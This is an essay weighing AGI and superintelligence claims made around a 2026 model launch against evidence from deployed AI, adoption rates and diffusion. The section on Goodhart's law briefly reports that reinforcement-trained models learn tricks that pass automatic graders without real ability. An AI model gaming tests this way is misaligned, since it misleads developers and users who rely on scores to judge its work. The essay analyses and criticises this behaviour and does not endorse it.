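# Can AI Companies' Claims About AGI and Superintelligence Be Judged from Experience with Deployed AI?

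## The claims, the terms and the kinds of evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do. Several companies have made AGI their stated goal, and in September 2026 some of the most powerful people in the industry said it exists. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words quoted in Axios' headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train the model, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

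Most people outside these companies know AI only as a product, so it is natural for them to compare the claims with what it does for them at work, what it costs and where it fails. But they first need to know what Brockman and Huang were claiming, which is surprisingly hard to determine.

Brockman was cautious about claiming AGI. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, gives a fuller version, in which he said that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he once predicted, and that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that its era had begun. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra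 and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". OpenAI's written announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains benchmark results and customer testimonials but no claim to AGI.

Huang made his September claim without hedging. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that he had a large financial stake in the answer, because Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, but that a financial stake does not make a claim false. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) counts this as the third time Huang had declared AGI. He had also done so in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast. According to Fortune (2026), Fridman asked whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said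 it could do so now, then pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. In September he did not use this test or offer another.

Within hours, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). The AGI Society, which has its own research conference and journal, examined Huang's and Brockman's statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found no definition, test or threshold in either. It added that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. The Next Web connected Brockman's remark with a phrase OpenAI has used elsewhere, systems "generally smarter than humans", but that phrase is also imprecise. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in an interview with Information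 Age which humans were meant and what the systems would be smarter at.

### AGI and superintelligence

The term "AGI" was in use before today's AI companies adopted it. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, traces it to a small group of researchers who still hoped for thinking machines in the 1990s, when AI had little funding or respect. They expected machines to reach the human level and then surpass it. Ben Goertzel, one of the group, calls that level "an arbitrary point". Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans across most cognitive tasks. A program that beats every human at chess is not superintelligent in this sense, because it can only play chess.

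Generality and level of performance are separate dimensions, as Musser explains. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which learns by predicting the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers generality alone enough for AGI, and on that basis he and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived. Many people who use the term now also require a high level of performance, and some of them use it to mean superintelligence.

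Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and an early user of the term AGI, has tried to clarify it with a scale, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. "Minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including rare achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. Superintelligence lies beyond that. The scale covers a very wide range, and without a specified level, a claim that AGI has arrived could refer to almost any point on it.

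### One model, several verdicts

OpenAI's best-known definition of AGI, from its charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) quote it as one of several definitions that they think mainly suit the business arrangements of the people who write them. Another of these definitions, from a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, set the threshold at $100 billion in profit. Johnson objects instead that "economically valuable" depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the threshold for AGI can change even if the model doesn't.

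Brockman believes OpenAI has reached AGI, though he did not say by which measure. Legg thinks Astra falls short of the standard in OpenAI's charter. He told the Financial Times that the model can do impressive things but does not, in his view, reach the level OpenAI itself had set, according to a Chinese report of the interview, 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Judging whether Astra meets the charter's standard would require comparing it with people across most kinds of paid work, and neither man offered such a comparison.

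Google DeepMind's own definition of AGI is a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Legg, his co-founder Demis Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika gave this definition in the opening essay of the DeepMind Institute, a forum they launched in September 2026. According to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026), they also wrote that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks. Under this definition, lacking a single basic ability that people have is enough to rule Astra out. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would be very surprised if nobody found things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

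Critics also tend to set a higher standard for range. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up ten tasks, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, and proposed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the standard of a "well-educated adult" concrete, but hardly any well-educated adults could write that screenplay. Forrester reasonably complains that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

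A third approach is based on learning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs puzzles to measure the gap between AI and people, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its latest test puts the player in an unfamiliar game without instructions. Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels when it could carry its reasoning over from one move to the next. Yet the foundation wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are small, closed and predictable, unlike the world. Astra has matched human efficiency in one kind of setting, but whether it can acquire any skill a human can is still an open question.

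Even "efficiently" can be measured in different ways. ARC Prize counts the moves a player makes in a new game. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person has, and would not need to take in the internet first. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors in the largest run in the company's history. The model is ahead of the typical person by ARC Prize's measure but far from efficient by Bach's.

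So Astra qualifies as AGI if generality alone is enough, fails to qualify if AGI means every human ability, and is in dispute if AGI means most paid work. A user's experience with the product therefore counts differently under each definition. One persistent failure at an easy task refutes a claim that the model has the full range of human abilities, but it is very weak evidence against a claim that the model meets the charter's definition, because the word "most" allows for many failures. A user who has to supervise the model at every step does have evidence against its being "highly autonomous", which the charter also requires. Ordinary use provides little evidence about efficient learning, since few customers count how many tries a model needs to learn something new.

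### Four kinds of claim

Company leaders also make claims of different kinds, often in the same interview. Four of them need separate treatment.

The claim that AGI exists now, as in Brockman's statement of 3 September 2026, is about a present system. Information Age reported that shortly before the launch Sam Altman, Brockman's chief executive, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, while allowing that it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least".

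A claim that AGI will exist by a certain date is a forecast. Legg has made the clearest one. In September 2026, 凤凰网 reported that he stood by his earlier estimate of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. Other people can check this forecast later because it has a definition, a deadline and a probability. Hassabis and his fellow directors made a looser forecast in the DeepMind Institute's opening essay of 16 September. They wrote of the remaining weaknesses that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon", which sets no date by which the forecast could be judged false.

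Claims about pace concern how fast AI is progressing, and they don't require a defined end point such as AGI. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a "speed limit" on AI development. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei's main worry was that the technology might be close to recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI models build stronger successors without human involvement. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (making a model do what people intend). A company that delays its own product because of a belief about pace at least gives something up by acting on that belief.

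The last claim is that superintelligence will follow. Altman made it most recently on a podcast released on 6 December 2026, saying that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", a point after which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) lists nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold among the things Altman expects. Altman also said that governments will have to limit how intelligent models may become relative to people. He had already written in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence.

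A person can accept some of these claims and reject others, as Legg does. He told the Financial Times that capabilities are advancing very, very fast, gave even odds on minimal AGI by 2028, and called it premature to say that AGI is here. A disappointed customer may likewise be right that Astra is not AGI without disagreeing with Amodei about how fast AI is advancing. The claim about superintelligence is even further from what customers can observe, because it concerns systems that nobody has used and a process of self-improvement that would take place inside the laboratories.

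### Who has experience of deployed AI

Deployment experience is what people learn from AI systems in real use, including from sales, usage records and failures. Customers, AI developers and firms that build products on their models each have a different kind of experience.

A customer knows the released product and a particular set of tasks. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that on the weekend of Huang's post he had asked an AI model to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model succeeded, but he had to sit there "babysitting it for three hours". A benchmark score leaves out this kind of detail. But Halperin was using GPT-5.6, the previous generation, while Huang was talking about Astra, which OpenAI had so far opened only to a limited set of organisations. Customers' impressions often lag behind the newest model in this way. Goertzel did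 get to use Astra, and he told Musser that it did nothing he could not have done himself, though it was faster. However, people mostly give a model jobs they already know how to do, and such jobs seldom reveal an ability the user lacks.

Firms that build on the models can compare them more systematically, since they run the same work through each new release. OpenAI's announcement includes assessments from several such firms. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, found Astra much better than its predecessor at complex legal tasks, particularly at pointing out assumptions that the documents don't support. Engineers at the trading firm Jane Street found that Astra's code needed fewer rounds of correction. These are informed judgements about actual work, but OpenAI chose them for its launch page and would not have included a firm that was unimpressed.

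A developer sees more of how its models are used than anyone else does. Brockman told Stratechery that about 300 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT every week, and no customer can observe use on that scale. OpenAI also learns from internal deployment, meaning its own use of its models, including many that are not yet released or never will be. During 2026 its staff had painstakingly written instructions showing the models how the company does things. Brockman said a number of these instructions made Astra's results worse, because the model found better approaches by itself. Outsiders could not have noticed this before launch, and they still have to rely on his account.

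The developer can see models that nobody else has. Within days of the Astra launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that the solution came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and that Astra formalised and verified it. The version of Astra released to customers also refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks that the unrestricted version can carry out. Capability, meaning what a model can do under good conditions, therefore exceeds what the public sees in use, and only the developer knows by how much.

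### The kinds of evidence

When firms adopt AI slowly, people disagree about whether the models are weak or whether this is ordinary diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households along with the changes in work it requires. A related argument is that if frontier research depends on applied feedback, the information from real use that developers can use to improve models, then poor commercial results should slow the laboratories too. Revenue, profits and adoption figures show what customers will pay for. Experiments and field studies compare people who work with AI to people who work without it. Employment and productivity statistics and financial market prices may show effects on the whole economy. Independent tests measure capability on tasks chosen by someone other than the developer. Companies' reports on their own use of AI cover unreleased models, but the companies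 have the most to gain from making a good impression. Comparing past forecasts with what happened helps in judging how far to trust new ones.

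## What slow adoption says about a model's ability

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answered readers who objected to his forecast that superintelligence will arrive by 2030. One of them, who gave his name as Jim, doubted that Patel had "a real job" in which he used AI every day. Jim, who did have such a job, wrote that "this is not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) conceded that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work, but he kept his forecast.

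Like many customers, Jim judged a claim about AI in general by how well AI performed at his own work. That performance is evidence, but how much it should count depends on the claim. The likelihood ratio is one way to work that out.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the observation is not evidence either way. A ratio below 1 is evidence against the claim, and the smaller the ratio, the stronger the evidence. Your new odds for the claim should be your previous odds multiplied by the ratio.

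Suppose most firms that try to hand a whole job to an AI give up. This example is invented, and the probabilities that follow are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

One claim is that AGI, as OpenAI's charter defines it, exists now. If firms could already use such a system, it would be odd for most of them to give up on it, so the probability of the observation is low, say 0.1. If the claim is false, the probability is much higher, say 0.6 rather than 1, because a weaker AI might still manage the routine jobs that firms try first. The likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. A person who began with even odds ends with odds of 1 to 6, a probability of one in seven, or about 14%.

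The same observation is much weaker evidence against the claim that AGI will exist within three years. Firms today would be working with models that fall short of AGI whether or not the forecast is right, so many would fail in both cases. Suppose the probability of the observation is 0.5 if the forecast is true and 0.6 if it is false. The first is slightly lower because models three years from AGI are probably somewhat better than models thirty years from it. The ratio is five sixths, which lowers even odds only to 5 to 6, or a probability of about 45%.

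| Claim | Probability of the observation if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | A belief of 50% becomes | A belief of 90% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI exists now | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1/6 | 14% | 60% |
| AGI within three years | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5/6 | 45% | 88% |

So one observation can be strong evidence against the first claim but very weak evidence against the second. Patel is consistent when he agrees with Jim about today's models and keeps his date for superintelligence, though he needs separate evidence for that date.

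Firms mostly use the same few models, so a single weakness in those models can cause failures at all the firms at once. A second survey of disappointed firms is therefore largely the same observation again, and its ratio should be much closer to 1. Applying a ratio of one sixth twice, as if the two observations were independent, would wrongly cut even odds to 1 to 36, a probability of under 3%.

The 0.1 matters most in the example, and people who disagree about whether slow adoption shows a lack of ability mostly disagree about this number. Someone who thinks firms are so badly organised that they would struggle to use even a real AGI might put it at 0.5. The ratio for "AGI exists now" would then also be five sixths, and even odds on that claim would also fall only to 45%.

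### The argument from skilled newcomers

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues in effect for a low number. Defenders of the models often say that firms outside software have got little value from AI so far because any technology takes a long time to spread. Patel calls this "cope". He quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who asks how highly skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join the economy straight away, and replies that AGI will be able to do the same things. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

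1. Skilled newcomers become useful to a firm quickly, although they start out knowing little about how it works.
2. An AGI could do whatever makes this possible for them.
3. An AGI would fit in even faster than a person.
4. Firms would want to employ it on a huge scale.
5. Firms have not taken on AI in this way.
6. So today's AI is not AGI.

Patel expects an AGI to fit into a company faster than a human hire because it could read all of the company's messages and files in minutes and absorb whatever the firm's other AI workers had learned. Employers also find it hard to tell good applicants from bad ones and lose a lot of money on their mistakes, but a firm that had found one good AI worker could avoid that risk by starting another copy. Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so Patel thinks firms would spend trillions on an AI that could do the same work, whereas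 AI companies now earn a tiny fraction of that.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it concerns a demanding kind of AGI. Patel suggests defining AGI as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. The conclusion also covers only the present. In December 2025 Patel expected AGI within a decade or two. He has since become far more bullish, yet in his reply to Jim he still called it "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and think it can automate all white-collar work. By his definition, then, Brockman and Huang were wrong in September, and he says so while making a forecast nearly as bold as Altman's.

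I find two weak points here worth dwelling on.

 

One concerns the definition of AGI, which Patel admits he has changed. He writes that in 2020 he would have been certain that a model as good as Gemini 3, which Google released in late 2025, could automate half of knowledge work. When it didn't, he decided that his earlier idea of AGI had been too narrow. That is a sensible way to learn from commercial results, but it can go too far. If AGI comes to mean whatever earns trillions of dollars, slow adoption shows by definition that AGI hasn't arrived, and is no longer evidence of what a model can do.

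The other concerns the immigrants, who are skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial. Legg's minimal AGI only has to match what most people can typically do. Firms also hire ordinary people, but they train and supervise them, often for months. Patel himself notes that the most able people produce a disproportionate share of the value in white-collar work, so comparing a model with the median person overestimates what the model will earn. Slow adoption is therefore weaker evidence against minimal AGI than against the 95% kind.

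### The argument from diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would choose a much higher number than 0.1. They explain why in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The word "normal" is misleading, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

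They separate four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is the decision by a person or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the slower change in organisations, laws and habits that lets people benefit from it. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan matched each stage with a measurement: benchmarks for methods, studies of how much a tool helps its users for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for diffusion. A delay at any stage keeps the later measurements low. Disappointing economic indicators are therefore poor evidence about the methods, because the delay could be in any of the three later stages.

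*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives an example of people not using an ability that was available to them. OpenAI had offered ChatGPT users "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, for almost a year, but fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically. Anyone who had judged the thinking models by their popularity would have badly underrated them. The example has limits, because a user who never selected a thinking model hasn't tested it, unlike a firm that tried to hand a job over to a model and gave up.

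The same essay predicts slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so on its account neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change how many people accept its view. It holds that slow adoption is about as likely with very capable AI as without it, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1.

Their historical model is the electrification of factories, which Philip Tomei of the AI Objectives Institute describes in *The Diffusion Dilemma* (Arena Magazine, 2025). A late nineteenth-century factory had one large steam engine that drove all the machines through belts and long rotating shafts. When electricity came, managers replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but changed nothing else, and they gained very little. About thirty years passed before a new generation of designers put a small motor on each machine, which let engineers arrange the machines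 to suit the work and run each at its own best speed. Tractors also spread slowly. They appeared in 1892, and by 1920 only 4% of American farms had one, although mechanised farming eventually raised American GDP by 8%.

Slow adoption can be a poor guide to a technology's ability. An observer in 1895 who judged the electric motor by factory output would have wrongly concluded that it was not much good. Early tractors are a weaker example, because they improved a great deal over the decades when farmers were adopting them, and some of the farmers who waited may have been right to.

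The problem with the analogy is that a motor, unlike a good engineer, cannot redesign a factory. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* guesses that the transition will take decades. A reply posted under the essay attributes the disagreement to what people compare AI with. Those who compare it with earlier technologies expect decades, while those who compare it with an immigrant who is already educated, acculturated and entrepreneurial expect years, months or even weeks. Byrnes, who is firmly in the second group, writes in the discussion of his own essay, *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, that AGI "is not labor automation, it's something entirely new". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may come gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

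Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the comparison with a new employee. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they say they are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents will ever be replacements a firm can drop into a job without careful testing and integration. They also object to the charter's definition of AGI because, in their view, whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work depends on how firms and governments arrange the work. They therefore call testing for it in a laboratory a "category error" and say people will be able to identify a system as AGI only in retrospect. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, make a related argument against writers who expect AGI to dissolve the "dross and cruft" of human institutions. Patel's argument requires only that firms do for an AI roughly what they do for a new employee, not that institutions dissolve.

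The newcomer is the better comparison for AGI in Patel's sense, because an AI that is useful only after a firm has reorganized around it is not doing what people do in those jobs. The motor may be a better comparison for the AI that firms can buy today, but both sides agree that today's AI falls short of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that even a much improved version of OpenAI's o3 model would probably fail badly at many real-world tasks. The two sides still disagree about whether outside barriers would hold back a system that did not fail at them.

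### Which barriers would also slow an AGI

Liability would probably slow the adoption of even a very able model. A client can sue a human accountant, and a professional body can bar one from practice, but neither can do this to a model, so somebody at the firm has to answer for its work. Narayanan and Kapoor point to medicine, where malpractice law, professional codes and medical device rules all discourage doctors from leaving decisions to ChatGPT. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. Still, liability usually requires a responsible person to sign off the work, and this takes less time when the work is more often right. Liability would therefore slow a better AI less, even if it never stopped being a barrier.

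Regulation can block the use of an AI system regardless of its ability. Whether an AI can do the whole job of a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think society shouldn't. The immigrant comparison supports their point. Foreign-trained doctors generally need a new licence before they can practise, and many repeat years of training to get it, even though they were competent when they arrived. But plenty of work needs no licence, and if firms also give up on AI for marketing or customer support, regulation is at most a small part of the reason.

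Access to data is harder to classify. Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI forecasts, analyses Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in *Lab vs. Life*. He lists several kinds of knowledge that an AI may be unable to get: trade secrets, private records, and the unwritten details of how a particular firm works. Patel's AI worker, which reads every message and file in minutes, would miss whatever nobody wrote down. A human newcomer also lacks this knowledge at first, but picks it up by watching colleagues and asking questions. An AI's failure is weak evidence about its ability if the firm keeps its files closed to it. But if the AI can see the files and question the staff and still doesn't learn how the firm works, it lacks an ability that people have.

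Narayanan and Kapoor also explain slow adoption by poor reliability, and here I would side with Patel.

 

Their example, which Newman repeats, is a sepsis prediction tool made by the American software company Epic. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. A hospital that stopped using it would have been responding to the tool's faults, which is not slow diffusion. Likewise, a model that gets a task right only under good conditions may have the capability in some sense, but it does not meet the charter's definition, which requires a system that firms can leave to do the job unsupervised.

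Cost is the barrier people most easily forget. Newman pointed out in 2023, in *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*, that a human-level AI costing $1,000 an hour would be a laboratory curiosity, while the same system at $1 an hour would be transformative. He estimated how fast the price might fall from two trends: chips were giving about 27% more computing per dollar each year, and AI algorithms were becoming twice as efficient every nine months. Together these cut the cost roughly tenfold every two years (1.27² × 2^(24/9) ≈ 10), so going from $1,000 to $1 would take six years. At that rate, an AGI could exist for several years while most firms sensibly ignored it. Patel assumes a low price and a good supply of chips when he describes a firm starting another copy whenever it needs one. A firm can easily check whether cost is the barrier by comparing its AI bill with the wage it would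 pay a person for the same work.

The right value for the 0.1 in the example therefore varies by field. In a hospital it might well be 0.5 or more. It should be much lower for unlicensed office work in a firm that can afford the model and has given it access to its files. Failures there deserve far more attention than an average across the economy.

### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

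New firms can help show whether adoption is slow because of old routines or because the models lack ability. Electricity changed manufacturing once engineers built new plants around it. If old routines are also what hold AI back, new firms, which have none, should be able to hand whole jobs to AI. If the models lack ability, new firms won't be able to do this either. Tomei wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet invented an organisation that makes full use of AI, except in start-ups' pitches to investors. That fits both explanations, because such an organisation would need able AI as well as a new design. Newman adds that start-ups, lightly regulated countries, or companies that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws could outcompete everyone else once the AI was good enough. A fast-growing firm that used AI for nearly all its jobs would be strong evidence that the models are able.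 The absence of such firms is weaker evidence that they aren't, since even a new firm has to deal with banks, customers and regulators whose procedures are old.

Failure rates are better evidence of a model's ability when firms have already granted access and permission. If a firm gives an AI the files, accounts and responsible manager it would give a new employee, most outside barriers are gone. If the AI still cannot do the job, it probably lacks the ability. A careful trial would give a new employee the same job under the same conditions, because people fail too when their instructions are poor. It would also record why the firm stopped. A pilot can end because the output was wrong or because the legal department vetoed it, and a survey that counts only abandoned pilots doesn't distinguish the two.

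What changed just before a success helps show whether the model or the organisation had been the obstacle. If a firm switches to a newer model without changing its procedures and the job now gets done, the old model's ability was the problem. The organisation was the problem if the same model succeeds once the firm reorganises the work. Real cases are often less clear-cut. GPT-5 brought a new model and automatic switching on the same day, so even the jump in the use of thinking models doesn't separate the two causes perfectly.

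An AI's success at part of a job can make it look more or less capable than it is. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written in early 2025, Newman applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process can save no more time than that part took. If an AI instantly does the work that took 30% of a job's hours, the other 70% remain. The firm still needs the employee and sees only a modest gain, even though the model may be superhuman at its share of the work.

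Newman's essay lists signs outsiders could watch for that AGI is close. One is that AI spreads beyond enthusiasts because it adapts to the task "just as a new hire would". He does not count regulation or entrenched interests as evidence of slow progress, unless they obstruct AI development itself. But if firms fail to use AI mainly out of inertia, because changing their habits is too much trouble, he suggests the AI may not be flexible enough to work with the habits they have. This usefully corrects the electrification story, in which inertia is only the fault of the factory owners.

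In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor planned to turn the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, their project for comparing AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents become capable enough to have large effects in a given field. They accept that reaching such thresholds would be a much harder test of their view that non-technical barriers matter most. Their explanation would gain considerable support if firms kept failing at the old rate after agents passed a well-chosen threshold, and Patel's would gain it if adoption followed within a year or two.

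### AGI in the laboratory and in the field

All of these tests concern systems that firms can use. In a 2023 essay, Newman asks whether "AGI" should mean such a system. AGI could be said to arrive when researchers can barely run a single human-level intelligence, without a body, on an entire data centre, or only when a factory owner can order a thousand affordable android workers for delivery on Monday morning. Newman thinks the two dates will probably be decades apart.

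Newman lists ten respects in which a system can be further along in the laboratory than in the field: cost, the number of copies that the available chips can run, quality of work, independence from human help, speed, training for particular jobs, fitness for messy real conditions, reliability and safety, control of a physical body, and adoption itself. These can progress at very different rates. Chess programs took about thirty years to go from passable amateur play to beating the world champion, and radiologists' jobs had changed little by 2023, eleven years after the breakthrough in image recognition that seemed to threaten them. A practitioner Newman quotes explained that much of a radiologist's work is talking to other doctors, and that every hospital is different and guards its data closely.

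The date that matters depends on which risk one is worried about. A few expert-level systems in one laboratory might be enough to help somebody design a biological weapon, but upending the whole economy would take many millions of copies, and probably robots as well. For AI that speeds up its own development, Newman says one would need to know how many virtual workers that takes and how talented they must be.

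If "AGI exists now" means that it exists in the field, failed attempts to hand over whole jobs to AI are strong evidence against it. If it means that a company has AGI running internally, firms would fail with the released models at nearly the same rate whether or not the claim is true, so the likelihood ratio in the worked example is close to 1. When Brockman spoke on 3 September, most firms could not yet have tried Astra, and their experience with older models had little bearing on whether he was right about it. It would therefore be unfair to criticize his claim because of those models' failures, but their success doesn't support it either.

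The two sides moved a little closer in 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. But he said his framework holds only until some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. In 2025 he and Kapoor had applied their thesis even to self-improving AI, though they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030 depends on this possibility. He and Narayanan still disagree about how likely it is, and firms' failed pilots with today's models provide little evidence on that question.

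## Whether AI can advance without feedback from use

Recursive self-improvement would happen inside the laboratories, so customers would get early warning of it only if the laboratories need their feedback. If developers can't make models much better without finding out how the current ones do in real jobs, a failed pilot at an accounting firm is an early sign of slow progress, because the developer still has to learn from accountants what went wrong. Otherwise, customers find out about a new ability only when a product that has it goes on sale.

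Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that developers need feedback from use. He expects AI to change the world almost beyond recognition within 50 years, but he doesn't think that automating AI research will quickly produce superintelligence in every field. He says that reaching it will take "laborious, painful and expensive deployment".

### Practice and missing data

When Reed wrote in May 2026, AI models could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam, but they were far from able to practise law and still lost at tic-tac-toe. He concludes from this unevenness that models get good at what they have a chance to practise, rather than building up a single general intelligence that they apply to everything.

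Much of the practice comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Specialist firms build the tasks and scoring programs, together called an environment. One such firm, Mechanize, says one engineer spends a week building each environment to patch one failure in a leading model. Reed doubts that anyone will reach superintelligence through a series of these week-long patches.

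Reed argues that for most work, the material for practice doesn't exist. The internet is full of writing about jobs but has few records of people doing them. Claude, Anthropic's model, can write persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is the big exception, because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself.

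Optimists reply that models will come to need far fewer examples. Reed answers that this doesn't help when there are none. He asks how good models would be at coding if the internet had never existed, and suggests that they are in that position now in most occupations.

### Goodhart's law and the market

A laboratory could try to simulate the missing practice. Reed's first objection is Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A test score is a fair guide to ability as long as nobody is trying to raise the score itself. RL trains the model only to raise its score, so it also reinforces any trick that scores well without making the model more able. The more intensive this training is, the less reliably the score measures ability. This problem already exists in coding, where project maintainers would reject almost half of the benchmark solutions that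 automatic graders accept.

People catch models gaming a test by comparing their scores with results in the world, and an isolated laboratory can't make that comparison for most jobs. Reed says the only useful test of whether an AI can run a restaurant is to have it open one. Without such tests, he expects automated researchers to produce a "Goodhart Singularity", in which models seem to approach superintelligence but are only getting better at the laboratory's own tests.

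Reed's second objection, which he admits is more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Whether a product is any good depends on what millions of people choose, and they reveal their preferences only by choosing. This information doesn't exist until the product is on sale, so a better simulation can't supply it. Reed gives the example of Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He plans for weeks before each game, but his plans are useless within five minutes because the other players have plans too.

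The market argument doesn't fully support Reed's conclusion. The best human executives don't have this information either, and they also have to launch a product to see whether it sells. A superintelligence would have to be far better than these executives, but it wouldn't have to know what nobody can know. Hayek's point therefore limits what any mind could achieve from inside a data centre, but an AI might still be better than the executives before it is deployed, provided it could learn from the first weeks of sales as they do.

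Reed doubts that automated researchers could develop this ability, continual learning, without a varied set of real problems to show which learning methods work. He says human learning evolved in response to such a set. But people can learn contract law and calculus, which our ancestors never faced while that ability was evolving. The problems may therefore have to be varied and real but not have to include the jobs the AI will later do, a requirement that a laboratory could meet much more easily.

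### The trade in training tasks

Patel (2025) reached a similar position from his own experience with AI tools. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he described spending more than a hundred hours on tools to clean up transcripts and pick out clips for his podcast. He rated the models five out of ten. It bothered him more that they stayed at five, while his human editors kept improving because they noticed small things and thought about what the audience liked.

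Patel compares teaching a model to teaching the saxophone. A child improves by blowing, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that you sent each pupil away after one mistake, wrote down what had gone wrong, and gave the notes to the next pupil, who had never touched the instrument. Nobody would learn to play, however good the notes became. Yet users can teach a model only in this way, by improving its written instructions. Models adapt within a session, and Patel found that their suggestions improved after he rewrote a paragraph for them. But they lost that improvement when the session ended.

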